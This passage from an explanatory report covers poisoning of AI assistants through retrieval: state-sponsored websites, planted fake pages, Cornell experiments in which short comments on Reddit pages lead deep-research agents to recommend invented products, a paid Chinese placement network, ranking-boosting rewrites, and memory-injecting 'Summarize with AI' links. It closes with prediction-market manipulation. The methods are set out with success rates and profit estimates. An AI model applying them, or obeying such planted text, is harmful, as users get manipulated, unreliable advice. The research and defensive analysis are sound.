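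The newspaper counted at least 11 websites, including Econora, which covers trade between Israel and the United States; Justorium, which covers law; and Fact Signal, which presents itself as a fact-checking site. The contract required at least 20 new pages a month aimed at chosen search terms, according to Greatreporter's *What Exactly Is Israel Doing to Influence AI Bot Responses* (2026), an article strongly critical of the campaign. Few people seem to visit the sites. The video on the front page of Allyvia, a site about the American alliance with Israel, had 364 views when Poulson checked it for *Israel expanded propaganda contract with Trump's former campaign manager*.

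Unlike the Pravda sites, these pages name their sponsor. In February, Clock Tower X (2026) filed an Allyvia article that argues for an American-owned nuclear facility in Israel. The article carries a notice at the bottom of the page that the company distributes it on behalf of the State of Israel. Someone who gets the argument from an assistant will see that notice only if the assistant includes it.

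The sums reported for the campaign are a poor guide to the cost of influencing a chatbot, since twenty web pages a month would cost a tiny fraction of them. The Quincy Institute, an American think tank critical of the campaign, puts the contract at $46.5 million over one year. But a June 2026 filing by Clock Tower X (2026) lists seven monthly payments of $4.5 million, from April to October, and labels all $31.5 million as digital advertising. The original contract also called for at least 50 million advertising views a month and content for young people on TikTok and YouTube.

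There is little evidence that the campaign has changed any answers. The Washington Examiner's reporters, writing during the war with Iran in early 2026, could not get ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude to cite any of the websites. YAC News, a small outlet, reported in *DOJ filings show Israel's $46.5m Parscale contract included a plan to manipulate* (2026) that by October Perplexity, Copilot and ChatGPT had cited material from Israel's contractors, but this claim seems to have no independent confirmation. Even if it is right, a citation may support a statement the assistant would have made anyway, or appear in an answer that rejects the source's argument. To measure an effect, someone would have to ask the same questions repeatedly before and after the pages went online, and compare any changes in the answers with changes on subjects the campaign had ignored.

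A second contractor, Piro Inc., works for Israel's Foreign Ministry. It disclosed two work orders worth $1 million in total, although The Jerusalem Post notes that the filings do not show whether Israel paid the full amount. The Hanover Institute for Public Policy, a project associated with the company, publishes reports on antisemitism in the United States. YAC News says that the institute published 124 reports in nine days and that AI wrote most of the text. Few people could have read about 14 reports a day, but that alone does not prove that the institute wrote them for machines.

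No comparable contract for another government seems to be public. Craig Holman, a lobbying expert at the advocacy group Public Citizen, told the Washington Examiner that he had never heard of a foreign or domestic lobbying interest trying to manipulate search results in this way. Israel's campaign is visible because Israel hired American firms that have to file their contracts. A government that used its own staff, or a company like TigerWeb in Crimea, would leave no such record, so the filings cannot show how common the practice is.

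## Planting text where AI assistants search

Early in 2026, BBC journalist Thomas Germain posted a page on his own website titled "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs". It described a contest in South Dakota that never took place and ranked him first, ahead of some invented reporters and some real ones who had given permission. The page took him about 20 minutes to write, according to Gizmodo. He told Scientific American that within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google's AI answers were repeating the ranking as fact. Anthropic's Claude did not repeat it, according to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026).

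Hardly anyone had searched for the subject, so Germain's page had no competition. Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, then tried to take the title with an article about a later contest in Paris that she had supposedly won, but the AI answer still named Germain. He thinks his page had gained support from other sites by then, including his own BBC article, which repeated the claim to expose it. A single page can fill a data void, but later pages have to compete with it.

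Google and OpenAI told Germain that they already knew about the problem and were working on it. Google also described its AI overviews as "99% spam-free", according to BGR's *You Can Easily Trick AI Chatbots Like ChatGPT And Gemini*. But Germain had published another page, about invented traffic police who were good at hula-hooping. When the Scientific American host searched for them while interviewing Germain, Google's overview praised a Sergeant Danny Chen of Portland for directing traffic with hoops.

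Companies use the same method to sell things. Germain found AI answers about a medical product that relied on a fake study its maker had put online. BGR lists cannabis gummies, hair-transplant clinics and gold retirement accounts among the BBC's other examples. BGR also describes a December 2025 study by Ahrefs, a marketing firm, in which ChatGPT relied on blogs and online lists for about 67 percent of its recommendations. The researcher considered a third of those sources low-authority sites.

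### Why retrieval is faster and cheaper than training

An assistant can find a planted page as soon as a search engine has indexed it, while text meant for training has no effect until a new model is released months later.

Influencing an assistant through the pages it retrieves is easier than influencing it through training data, because a planted page has fewer competitors. Planting a backdoor in training data took about 250 documents, and an experiment that planted product preferences in pre-training data used 100 million tokens. If an assistant reads ten pages before it answers, a single planted page makes up a tenth of its sources. The page has to rank well in search, but it does not have to pass the developer's training filters.

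Someone who plants text on a web page can also find out quickly whether it works. A seller, for example, can ask the assistant the next day, rewrite the page and ask again. Someone who plants text for training has to wait for the next model to come out. If the text has had no effect, they cannot tell whether the developer discarded it or the model failed to learn from it.

Influence through retrieval is also easier to undo, since nobody has to retrain a model. The actor may have to keep updating the page, which isn't necessary for a false claim in a model's weights. In the Ahrefs study, publishers had updated nearly 80 percent of the more than 1,000 cited blog posts within the year.

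### How one page reaches many questions

Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) found, in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, that these agents often retrieve the same public pages for related questions. This overlap could help a seller decide where to plant text, because the seller cannot know how a user will word a question. Deep-research agents seem to add to that difficulty by splitting each question into many searches before they write a long report with citations.

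The researchers, who work at Cornell Tech, ran 176 questions through three open systems named STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. The questions fell into 11 clusters, each on one topic, such as antivirus software, brunch or how to cancel a Comcast contract. User-generated content made up 17 to 23 percent of the pages that the agents retrieved, and more than half of it came from Reddit. The researchers measured how often a page u came up within a cluster by its recurrence:

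ρ_A(u; Q) = (1/|Q|) · Σ_{q∈Q} 1[u ∈ R_A(q)]

Q is the set of questions in the cluster, and R_A(q) is the set of pages that agent A retrieves for question q. The term inside the sum is 1 if page u is in that set and 0 otherwise, so the recurrence ρ is the share of questions for which the agent retrieves the page. OmniThink retrieved one YouTube video for all 11 questions in a cluster on product comparisons, so that video has a recurrence of 1.

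On every system, at least 10 of the 11 clusters had a public page that came up for two or more questions. STORM and Co-STORM had 37 such pages in common, so a comment on one of them could reach users of both. The number of recurring pages varied by topic. Questions about cancelling Comcast led to between 8 and 48, depending on the system, but questions about weight-loss supplements led to at most one. The researchers chose topics on which they expected forums to matter, so these figures do not represent ordinary searches.

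To exploit this pattern, an attacker can search for the topic in many ways and note which public pages keep coming up. The attacker then writes a short recommendation that suits the whole topic and posts it as a comment or an edit on one of those pages.

### What the planted comments achieved

Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov emulated the attack because posting false recommendations would have misled real readers. The agents ran real searches, and a program added the planted text to the chosen page's entry in the results before the agents received them. If a search did not return that page, the program changed nothing.

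In one run, the program added a sentence about an invented restaurant, Sol Azteca, to a search result from a Reddit forum on food in Austin. Co-STORM's report then described Sol Azteca as highly recommended, in the same paragraph as real restaurants, and cited the Reddit page.

The researchers recorded three outcomes for each run. Exposure (E) means that the agent received the altered page, citation means that the report cited it, and mention (M) means that the report named the invented product. No report named the product without exposure, so

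Pr[M] = Pr[E] · Pr[M | E]

With one altered page per cluster and about 13 added words, the rates were:

| Agent | Exposure | Citation | Mention | Mention, given exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 55.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 34.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |

The paper's abstract gives a citation rate of 38 to 51 percent, but those figures match the last column. Across all runs, the product appeared in 22 to 37 percent of reports, rising to 33 to 46 percent with three altered pages per cluster.

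These results come from agents that received only search snippets of about 25 words, because Reddit blocks their direct requests for pages. The researchers also tested the agents on whole Reddit threads with about 130 planted words at the end of each, which made up less than 4 percent of the text the agents retrieved. With three altered threads per cluster, 18 to 31 percent of reports still named the product.

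Some inventions were more believable than others. After exposure, an invented roadside-assistance service appeared in 45 to 100 percent of reports, depending on the agent, while an invented cryptocurrency appeared in 0 to 30 percent. Very short texts were also less effective. With an eight-word text in the Comcast cluster, Co-STORM cited the page every time but named the product in only 15 percent of reports. With about 21 words, it named the product in all of them.

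The gain formula shows that a planted comment can be profitable even at a modest rate. Suppose 1,000 people a month ask STORM about a topic, and a seller's comment has a 50 percent chance of surviving moderation and appearing in the search result. With STORM's rates, r is 0.5 × 0.762, or 0.381, and d is 0.486, so the seller can expect about 185 mentions a month. If one mention in a hundred leads to a sale with $30 of profit, the comment brings in about $56 a month for a few minutes of work.

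The 50 percent in this example is a guess, because the researchers did not test how long such comments last or how search results change over time. In their snippet experiment, they also assumed that the search engine would show the planted sentence. A real snippet shows about 25 words from a thread that may contain thousands, so it may never include a new comment at the bottom. They chose their target pages from the agents' own search records, which an outsider would have to approximate with ordinary searches. The agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so newer models may be harder to fool.

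The evidence on commercial products is indirect because the researchers could not alter what OpenAI's and Google's deep-research agents retrieve, so they only counted citations. User-generated pages made up 623 of Gemini Deep Research's 5,157 citations (12.1 percent) and 3 of OpenAI Deep Research's 748 (0.4 percent). A planted comment could therefore plausibly reach Gemini's reports and would be much less likely to reach OpenAI's, although an agent can also use pages that it does not cite.

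After an early draft of the paper drew press coverage, moderators of a Reddit forum on medical supplements said that people were already trying this on their forum. The researchers then gave Co-STORM 460 questions adapted from such forums, most of them about substances that American regulators have not approved. The altered page reached the agent in 21.5 percent of runs, and 10 percent of the reports named a compound that does not exist. The simple filters the team tried did not reliably catch the planted text.

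### A paid network on Chinese platforms

Some companies already sell this kind of influence. A GEO vendor in China writes promotional articles for its clients and publishes them through accounts it controls on platforms that assistants search. In *GEOHUNTER*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) mapped one such network and then looked for its articles in the answers of nine assistants.

No list of the network's accounts exists, so the researchers bought two articles about a fictitious company from a vendor. The two accounts that published them were the starting point. A language model picked out client names from the titles of an account's other articles, and the researchers searched the platforms for the rarer names to find more accounts. They added an account to the network if it met at least one of three conditions:

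- it promoted several clients
- its titles for a client closely matched those of another account
- it posted about a client within a day of at least two other accounts.

Each new account could supply more names to search for, and the search stopped when it turned up few new accounts.

It produced 3,755 accounts on three platforms: Bilibili, a video site that also carries articles; Baijiahao, which belongs to the search company Baidu; and 360kuai, which belongs to Baidu's rival Qihoo 360. Tang and colleagues analysed 1,985 of these accounts and counted 466,357 paid promotional articles, which they call placements.

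The researchers bought two of the articles themselves and inferred which others were paid. Only 11 percent of the placements have an identified client's name in the title, and software classified the rest from the wording of titles and the history of each account. A human annotator agreed with the labels on 89 percent of 153 sampled articles.

The test of the accounts gives little evidence that the researchers' rule can exclude accounts unconnected to the network. An annotator judged that 65 of 72 sampled accounts belonged to the network. The rule accepted 60 of those 65, but also 5 of the 7 that did not belong. So 92 percent of the accounts it accepted belonged to the network, compared with 90 percent of the whole sample. The network may also be larger than the count, since the researchers estimate that they found only about two-thirds of the Bilibili accounts that such a search could reach.

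The articles seem to be meant for machines. The median account on Bilibili has 9 followers, although many are named like news outlets. Nearly all the placements for lesser-known clients promote ordinary goods and services, including health products and loans. Between 2024 and 2025, as Chinese assistants began to search the web, ranked lists of products grew from 16 to 57 percent of the placements on the main group of Bilibili accounts. The titles of these lists often contain the year and repeat the words a buyer might type.

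To see whether assistants used these articles, the researchers asked nine of them for recommendations in nine product categories, usually three times each. They then traced the 1,580 cited pages that they could retrieve, using three definitions:

| Definition | What counts as the network's page | Share of cited pages |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | An account in the network published it | 4.5% |
| Extended | Also copies on other sites, recognised by title or author | 7.2% |
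| Broad | Also any page that names the client | 20% |

The strict figure misses copies on sites that the researchers did not search, and the broad one includes genuine news and reviews. Shares also varied widely between assistants. Baidu's assistant, Wenxin, had the highest shares, from 18 to 38 percent, and drew 27 percent of its citations from Baidu's own Baijiahao. ChatGPT cited no page that met the strict or extended definition. The researchers used ChatGPT through a developer interface, with models from 2024, so its figures may not match what users of the current product see.

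In one campaign for a bicycle brand, 188 accounts have published 1,185 articles naming the brand since June 2024. Many of the articles describe the market as "one king and four queens", with the brand as king. Wenxin repeated this ranking in two of three answers about road bikes. Google's AI Overviews named an established rival as king and attributed the brand's title to commercial promotion.

### Whether the placements changed the answers

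For a larger test, Tang and colleagues chose 14 clients with long-running campaigns and paired each with a leading brand in its category. They collected 334 answers from eight assistants. The answers named the client 52 percent of the time and the category leader 68 percent of the time. The 16-point gap could be due to chance, because the answers came from only 14 different questions. Allowing for that, the researchers found a plausible range from 37 points in the leader's favour to 7 points in the client's.

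The results varied widely by category. In five categories, including exam preparation and home storage devices, answers named the client at least 79 percent of the time. In four others, including cat food and air conditioners, answers named it at most 17 percent of the time. The researchers could not explain the difference, and whether a category had a dominant leader did not account for it.

Clients that published more articles were not named more often in answers. The researchers compared each client's number of placements over the past year with how often answers named it. The rank correlation, which is 0 when two rankings are unrelated and 1 when they agree completely, was −0.26. With 14 clients, a value that far from zero could easily arise by chance. All 14 had published a lot, which might have hidden an effect, so the researchers also tested 40 other clients at four levels of publishing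 volume and found a correlation of −0.002. At the four levels, answers named the client in 11 of 30, 11 of 29, 5 of 30 and 13 of 30 cases.

A flat relationship between the number of articles a brand buys and how often assistants mention it has several possible explanations. A few articles may be enough to get a brand into the answers, and more may add nothing. The articles may do very little, and assistants may name brands that are well known for other reasons. It may also be that brands assistants rarely mention buy more articles, which would hide a real benefit. A client deciding how much to spend would need to know which explanation is true, but none supports paying for ever more articles.

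Tang and colleagues warn that all their results on answers are associations. In the first set of questions, assistants named the client in 59 percent of answers that cited a page naming it, and in 15 percent of the others. Effective placements could explain this gap, but so could the client's popularity, because a popular brand would appear on more pages and in more answers without paying for anything.

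The comparison with category leaders cannot settle the matter either, because it does not show how often assistants would have named the clients without the placements. Settling it would take a before-and-after test or a comparison with similar brands that bought no articles. The fictional smartwatch promoted by the broadcaster CCTV is better evidence that planted pages can change answers, though it was a single demonstration made for television. Assistants recommended the watch within days as the best in its category, and because it did not exist, it had no customers or honest reviews that could explain the recommendation.

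Planted articles also failed to hide an established public record. The researchers asked whether a client that sells stock-market advice was reliable, and 19 of 25 answers mentioned that a regulator had penalised it, even though the network had published articles defending it. The network did better at promoting its own industry. Of 25 answers about which GEO vendor to choose, 21 named at least one vendor that advertised through these accounts.

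### Which kinds of rewriting work

Getting an assistant to retrieve a page is only half the task, since the model must then prefer that page's product to the others it reads about. Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GEO-BENCH*, tested 15 ways of rewriting or extending a product description for this purpose. They gave language models lists of up to ten items, mostly products, and asked them to rank each list before and after changing one description. All the tests ran offline, so they do not show whether a live search engine would have found the page. If the item moves from rank r_b to rank r_a in a list of L items, the gain is

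gain = (r_b − r_a) / (L − 1)

A move from last place to first scores 1, and a move from seventh to fourth in a list of ten scores 3/9, or 0.33. These are average results for some of the methods on the main test model, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters:

| Method | Average gain | Items moved to first place |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated attempts, with the ranker's response to each | 0.179 | 24% |
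| Rewriting in all the tested styles at once | 0.125 | 22% |
| Adding quotations | 0.105 | 15% |
| Adding citations | 0.098 | 12% |
| Adding statistics | 0.090 | 10% |
| A more authoritative tone | 0.083 | 9% |
| One persuasive addition, written without feedback | 0.053 | 7% |
| Strings computed from the model's weights | 0.013 to 0.031 | 0 to 10% |

In a list of ten, a gain of 0.125 is slightly more than one place. Simpler language, smoother prose and technical terms gained 0.02 at most. Adding sources and figures helped more than writing clearly. However, the benchmark measured only rank, and no human readers judged whether the changes made a description more useful.

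The best method used the ranking model's output as feedback. A language model proposed additions to the description, the ranking model ranked the list with each one, and the search continued from the most successful. When the same language model wrote an addition without this feedback, the gain was less than a third as large. Access to the ranking model's weights helped much less than the feedback, at least when the attacker did not know the exact prompt the ranking service used. This result favours outsiders, because an ordinary seller can ask an assistant questions but cannot inspect its weights.

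Rewriting that works on one system may fail on another. No method gained more than 0.099 on GPT-4o-mini, while rewriting in all styles gained 0.279 on a Mistral model. Adding quotations raised an item on all four language models but lowered it on an older kind of ranking system, which scores each item separately against the query. A search engine that uses such a system might therefore drop the page before it reaches a language model.

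Nimase and colleagues also found that the measured gain can depend more on the evaluation than on the added text. They scored the same additions from StealthRank, a method that uses the model's weights, in two ways. StealthRank's own evaluation script gave an average gain of 0.25, and the benchmark's gave 0.05. On one dataset the gain fell from 0.43 to 0.03, or from almost four places in a list of ten to about a quarter of a place.

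The two scripts differed in how they formatted the prompt, listed the products and worded the request. The benchmark also took the median over ten random orders of the list, because language models favour items in some positions. The researchers did not test these differences one at a time, so the cause of the drop is unknown. When a vendor reports a large gain from its own test, the gain may come from quirks of that test. The benchmark's figures also depend on its choice of prompt.

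### Instructions hidden in "summarize" buttons

Companies can also try to influence an assistant through the notes it keeps about a user. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts meant to do this. The prompts came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and law.

Many websites now have a button labelled "Summarize with AI". The button is a link that opens the user's assistant with a request already filled in from text in the web address. In the cases Microsoft found, this text included both a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company, for example as a trusted source for future citations. Some requests included a whole advertisement for the assistant to store, with product features and selling points.

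All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. They needed little skill, because a free software package called CiteMET, which its promoters describe as a way to "build presence in AI memory", supplies the code for such buttons. Website plugins also supply it.

Microsoft counted attempts but did not report a success rate. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported in its own assistant, Copilot. The company sells both Copilot and software that detects such links, so it has a commercial interest in describing the threat as serious and its own products as protected.

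A successful note reaches only the person who clicked, but it can affect the answers to all their later questions on the subject, including ones where the company's pages would never have ranked in search. A financial blog that gets an assistant to remember it as the best source on cryptocurrency might influence one reader's decisions for months. Microsoft also warns that an assistant that trusts a whole site may trust the comments on it, which would give commenters some of the site owner's influence.

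Few users would think to look for such a note in the assistant's settings. They can see the full address before clicking by holding the pointer over the button. Security staff can search an organisation's email for AI assistant links containing words such as "remember" or "trusted source".

### Retrieval compared on the same measures

The measures used for training data show how much less text an outsider needs here, and how much less certain the duration is:

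| Study | Cost or amount | Reach | Effect | Duration | Detectability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germain's test, in Scientific American | One page, about 20 minutes | Anyone who asks about a subject with no other pages | ChatGPT and Google's AI answers repeated the claim | Began within 24 hours; an AI answer still named Germain after his BBC article | The assistant's link, if it gives one, leads to the page |
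| Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov | About 13 words on one public page per topic | 57% to 76% of runs on the topic | 22% to 37% of reports named an invented product | Not tested; depends on moderators and search rank | The text reads like an ordinary comment |
| Tang and colleagues | 466,357 placements by 1,985 accounts | 4.5% to 20% of cited pages | Answers named clients 52% of the time; the placements' own effect is unknown | For clients with at least 50 placements, the longest campaign typically lasted 196 days | Single articles look normal; shared titles and timing reveal the network |
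| Nimase and colleagues | One rewrite, or about 74 trial rankings per item | Any list that already includes the item | Average gain of up to 0.179 on the main model | Not tested | A language model set to flag 6% of original texts flagged 10% to 76% of the strongest rewrites, depending on style |
| Microsoft | A free plugin | One user per click | Not measured | Until the user deletes the note | Visible in the link and in the assistant's memory settings |

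## What happens when many actors push at once

The experiments on planted text tested one campaign at a time, but a popular subject on the live web may attract hundreds. If the people behind these campaigns want different things, their efforts might cancel out, leaving an assistant's answers roughly the same as if they were based only on honest pages.

Opposing efforts to influence an AI system can cancel out under fairly strict conditions. For example, two hot-tub makers may each want the system to recommend their tub over the other's. If a recommendation is worth the same to both, and they can place pages on the same websites at the same price, they will buy about the same number of pages and neither will get ahead. Both waste their money, as in a prisoner's dilemma, but the buyer gets much the same advice as before.

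The same two makers promote competing brands, but both say on their pages that hot tubs relieve sciatica, and no company earns anything by advising people against hot tubs. As more makers join in, the brand recommendations may stay balanced while the medical claim gets steadily more support.

Buyers would gain from a correction, but each has little reason to pay for one. Suppose the claim earns the makers $1 million and costs 500,000 buyers $3 each, or $1.5 million in total. Even if a $500 page could correct the assistant's answer, no buyer would spend that much to save $3. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson described how a small group with a lot to gain organises easily, while members of a large group with little at stake each wait for someone else to pay. Consumer organisations, regulators and Wikipedia's volunteers correct some claims, but they are unlikely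 to correct a $3,000 claim about phone cases.

Access can be just as unequal as money, as it is between a government that scripts the news and the critics it censors.

Companies do defend themselves against claims about their own products. In Digiday's *WTF is AI poisoning?*, Jordan Parkes of the research company ZeroClick Labs describes clients who join Reddit discussions to correct misinformation, hoping that assistants will pick up the corrections too. Charlie Terry, who runs the agency CEEK, thinks an established brand is harder to attack than people assume, because AI models draw on many sources. Having many sources protects companies with plenty of coverage more than new ones, and neither will spend money correcting claims that flatter their whole industry.

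### Cancelling on average

Campaigns of equal strength can still make individual answers worse. Suppose an event has a 50 percent chance of happening, and an assistant that read only honest pages would say so. Two rival groups plant pages, and the wording of the question determines whose pages the search returns. The assistant tells half its users 80 percent and the other half 20 percent. The average forecast is still 50 percent, but each user gets a forecast that is off by 30 percentage points.

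Squared error shows the damage. If p is the true probability and ε is the total push on an answer, with ε independent of whether the event happens, the expected squared error is

p(1 − p) + E[ε²]

The pushes average zero here, but the error still rises from 0.25 to 0.25 + 0.3², or 0.34, because it depends on their squares. An auditor who checked only whether the assistant leaned towards one group would find nothing wrong.

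Adding more actors doesn't necessarily make an answer more reliable. If 100 actors each move the answer by one percentage point, up or down at random, the typical net shift is √100, or 10 points. With 400 actors it is 20 points, so the answer is less reliable even though each actor has a smaller share of the total influence.

The average may shift too, because planted pages displace honest ones. Suppose an assistant reads ten pages and averages their estimates of the chance of some event. Two are honest pages that put it at 10 percent. One group has planted four pages that put it at 100 percent, and an opposing group has planted four that put it at 0. The assistant reports 42 percent. Although the two groups are evenly matched, their pages average 50 percent and pull the answer most of the way there, whatever the true chance is.

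A real assistant doesn't take a simple average, and nobody seems to have tested how one responds to rival campaigns planted in varying proportions. The closest thing to such a test is the contest over the invented hot-dog title, in which Katie Notopoulos's later page failed to displace Thomas Germain's.

### Counting copies as separate evidence

Cancellation also depends on how a predictor treats repetition. Someone who gives a claim a 10 percent chance of being true holds odds of 1 to 9. If a source doubles the odds, they become 2 to 9, which is a probability of about 18 percent. Ten independent sources of that strength would double the odds ten times:

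(1/9) × 2¹⁰ = 1024/9, or a probability of about 99 percent

If the ten pages all copied one source, they provide no more evidence than that source alone, and the right answer is still 18 percent. A predictor that counts the copies as independent becomes nearly certain of a claim that is probably false.

Such a predictor becomes erratic when rival campaigns plant copies. Suppose one side plants 100 pages that each double the odds, and the other plants 95 that each halve them. The five extra pages multiply the odds by 32, which raises the probability from 10 to 78 percent. If the other side had been five pages ahead, the probability would have fallen to 0.3 percent. The result depends on the difference between the two totals, which can be many pages even when two large campaigns are almost the same size.

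The experiments suggest that actual assistants give extra copies less weight than this. When Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov altered three pages on a topic instead of one, reports named the invented product more often, but far less than three times as often. In the Chinese GEO network, clients with more articles were not named more often. Deduplication removes near-identical pages before training, but filters and readers can't always tell when ten differently worded pages share an origin. An article debunking a claim can also add to the number of pages that repeat it, as Germain's BBC article may have done.

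### What average accuracy conceals

A developer who tests a model usually reports the share of questions it answers correctly. If a company corrupted the model's answers to one question in 10,000, its measured accuracy would fall by at most 0.01 percentage points.

An ordinary test would not reveal a change to one answer in 10,000. A random sample of 1,000 questions has a 90 percent chance of containing none of the affected ones. On a test of 10,000 questions, the score of a model with 90 percent accuracy will vary by about 0.3 percentage points by chance, which is thirty times the 0.01-point change. Yet if users ask two billion questions, one in 10,000 amounts to 200,000 answers, the same number that made a planted page about phone cases profitable.

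Many small campaigns can do serious damage together. If 1,000 companies each corrupted the answers to a different 0.01 percent of questions, up to 10 percent of answers could be wrong. The developer would notice such a large drop in accuracy, but removing any one company's pages would restore only 0.01 percentage points.

### How prediction markets punish manipulators

In a prediction market, people bet on events by trading shares. A typical share pays $1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of 60 cents implies about a 60 percent chance. Someone who wants the event to look more likely can buy shares until the price reaches 70 cents. If the true chance is 60 percent, each share bought at 70 cents loses an average of 10 cents, which a better-informed trader can expect to gain by betting against the manipulator. The reward for correcting the price grows with the size of the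 error.

Hanson, Oprea and Porter gave some traders in a laboratory market an incentive to distort the price (*Information Aggregation and Manipulation in an Experimental Market*, 2006). Those traders made biased offers, but the others compensated by changing the prices they would accept, and the market's prices were no less accurate.

*A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) presents a theoretical model in which traders know that a manipulator is present but are unsure what price the manipulator wants. The traders correct for the push they expect, so the manipulator's average target doesn't affect the price. The unpredictable part of the push remains and gives informed traders more to gain.

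The reason is easiest to see in a simple version of the standard market model they adapted, which the economist Albert Kyle developed. An informed trader's expected profit in it is

½ · σ_v · σ_u

Here σ_v is the uncertainty about a share's value, and σ_u is the typical size of orders from people who trade without information. If σ_v is 20 cents and σ_u is 100 shares, the informed trader has an expected profit of $10. A manipulator whose unpredictable trades raise σ_u to 300 shares increases that profit to $30. If the necessary research costs $20, it becomes profitable, and the price then reflects knowledge that nobody would otherwise have gathered.

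In *Rah Price Manipulators* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that rich manipulators with political aims would be good for markets on climate change, provided that almost anyone can trade. This depends on informed traders who know that manipulation is likely and have enough money to bet against the manipulator.

### A field experiment in which the effects lasted

Many real markets are too small to attract such traders. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, ran an experiment on 817 markets at Manifold, a website where people bet with a currency called mana. At the time, users could turn their winnings into charitable donations but not into cash. The researchers chose at random whether to push each price up by 5 percentage points, push it down by 5 or leave it alone. They then compared the markets they had pushed up with those they had pushed down:

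| Time after the bet | Average gap between the two groups |
|---|---|
| Immediately | About 10 points |
| 7 days | 7.5 points |
| 30 days | 6.9 points |
| 60 days | 5.6 points |

Other traders undid a quarter of the push in the first week and less than half of it within 60 days. The 60-day figure includes 46 markets whose outcomes were already known. In the markets still open, the gap was 5.9 points.

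Manifold's pricing rule shows why correction was slow. A program holds y "yes" shares and n "no" shares, sets the price of "yes" at n/(n + y), and keeps the product y·n constant when people trade. If it holds 100 of each, the price is 50 percent. A manipulator can raise it to 55 percent by spending 10.55 units of currency on about 20.1 shares. If the true chance is 50 percent, those shares are worth 10.05 units, so the manipulator loses only half a unit on average. A trader who pushes the price back can expect to gain the same half unit, which is hardly worth the effort of finding the error.

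Traders may also mistake the new price for information. A trader who knows little about a question may see a price of 55 percent, assume that earlier bettors had a reason, and leave it alone. Rasooly and Rozzi therefore expected faster correction where traders had another estimate to consult. In markets whose question also appeared on Metaculus, a separate forecasting site, 47 percent of the push disappeared within a week, compared with 23 percent in the others, though this difference was only weakly significant. The figure was 33 percent in markets with more traders than the median and 17 percent in those with fewer.

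The researchers had left out any market that would have cost more than 200 mana (worth about $2 in donations when the experiment began) to move. The average market had only 27 traders. In a second experiment, on 110 Manifold markets that used a currency redeemable for dollars, prices again moved partway back within a week but stayed distorted. This experiment cost an average of $15.72 per market.

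These results don't show how a market with millions of dollars at stake would respond. The researchers' model predicts that a push of a given size would last longer there because it would cost more to undo, but it would also cost more to make. The harm in the main experiment was small. After a week, each group was off by about 3.75 points, which adds 0.0014 to the expected squared error. A repeated or larger campaign might do more harm, although the researchers suspect that traders would find a very large jump suspicious and reverse it.

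Suspecting manipulation can also do harm. In *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021) asked participants acting as managers to choose policies with the help of market prices. When manipulators were present, the managers made too little use of the information in the prices. Merely suspecting manipulation led them to worse policies, even when nobody had manipulated anything. They gave up useful information, since market prices can help people who have no other information. In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, Oprea, Porter and colleagues found that outsiders who saw only the prices forecast asset values significantly better than they could without them.

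### Bettors who interfere with the record

A bettor can also profit by changing the outcome, or the record that a market uses to decide who won. Other traders may correct a false price, but they lose their money if somebody falsifies the record.

French police are investigating whether someone tampered with a weather sensor at Charles de Gaulle Airport in Paris, according to Michigan Public's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026). An anonymous trader on Polymarket, a large prediction market, had bet $119 that the city's temperature on 15 April 2026 would pass the equivalent of 64 degrees Fahrenheit. The airport's sensor recorded a sudden rise that no other station nearby detected, and the trader made a $21,398 profit. Forum users guessed that somebody had held a lighter or a battery-powered hair dryer to the sensor.

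Bettors won twice in one month on unexpected temperature spikes in Paris, according to *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim). Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that total betting was more than double the usual volume for a daily Paris temperature contract. The French weather service inspected the station and filed a complaint of tampering. Polymarket now uses a sensor at another Paris airport.

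At the odds the trader got, a $119 bet breaks even if it wins about one time in 180. Leaving aside the risk of prosecution, someone able to heat the sensor would therefore need only a tiny chance of success to justify the bet. The two sides of a bet have equal and opposite stakes, but their influence didn't cancel out here, because the people who bet against a warm day had no reason to guard a thermometer.

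A map may have served the same purpose in November 2025. Polymarket was taking bets on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian city of Myrnohrad by the middle of the month, and it relied on a map by the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a think tank in Washington. The map briefly showed a Russian advance that hadn't happened, the bet paid out, and the advance then disappeared from the map, according to 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting*. ISW (2025) apologised and confirmed that the edit was unauthorised. Its statement didn't mention gambling, as Responsible Statecraft points out. The timing suggests a connection with the bet but doesn't prove one. 404 Media dates the edit to the morning of 15 November, while ISW dates it to the following night.

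In a third case, bettors pressured a journalist. On 10 March 2026 Emanuel Fabian of The Times of Israel reported that an Iranian missile had hit open ground near Jerusalem. Polymarket users had bet on whether a missile would strike Israel that day, and an intercepted missile didn't count. Strangers began asking Fabian to change his report, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A journalist reported a missile strike. Then came the death threats* (2026). One, who said he stood to lose $900,000, offered Fabian money and threatened his life.

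Fabian considered giving in because the detail hardly mattered to anyone else. He refused, partly because he expected bettors to make more demands, and went to the police. About $200,000 had been at stake at the end of 10 March, but people bet another $7 million during the dispute. Polymarket settles such disputes by a vote among holders of a cryptocurrency token, so the late bettors were in effect predicting the vote.

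A short news item can therefore become worth millions of dollars after it is published, without its author knowing. The same item may also be an assistant's best source. If Fabian had changed his report, assistants would probably have repeated the change, even though the bettors cared only about the payout.

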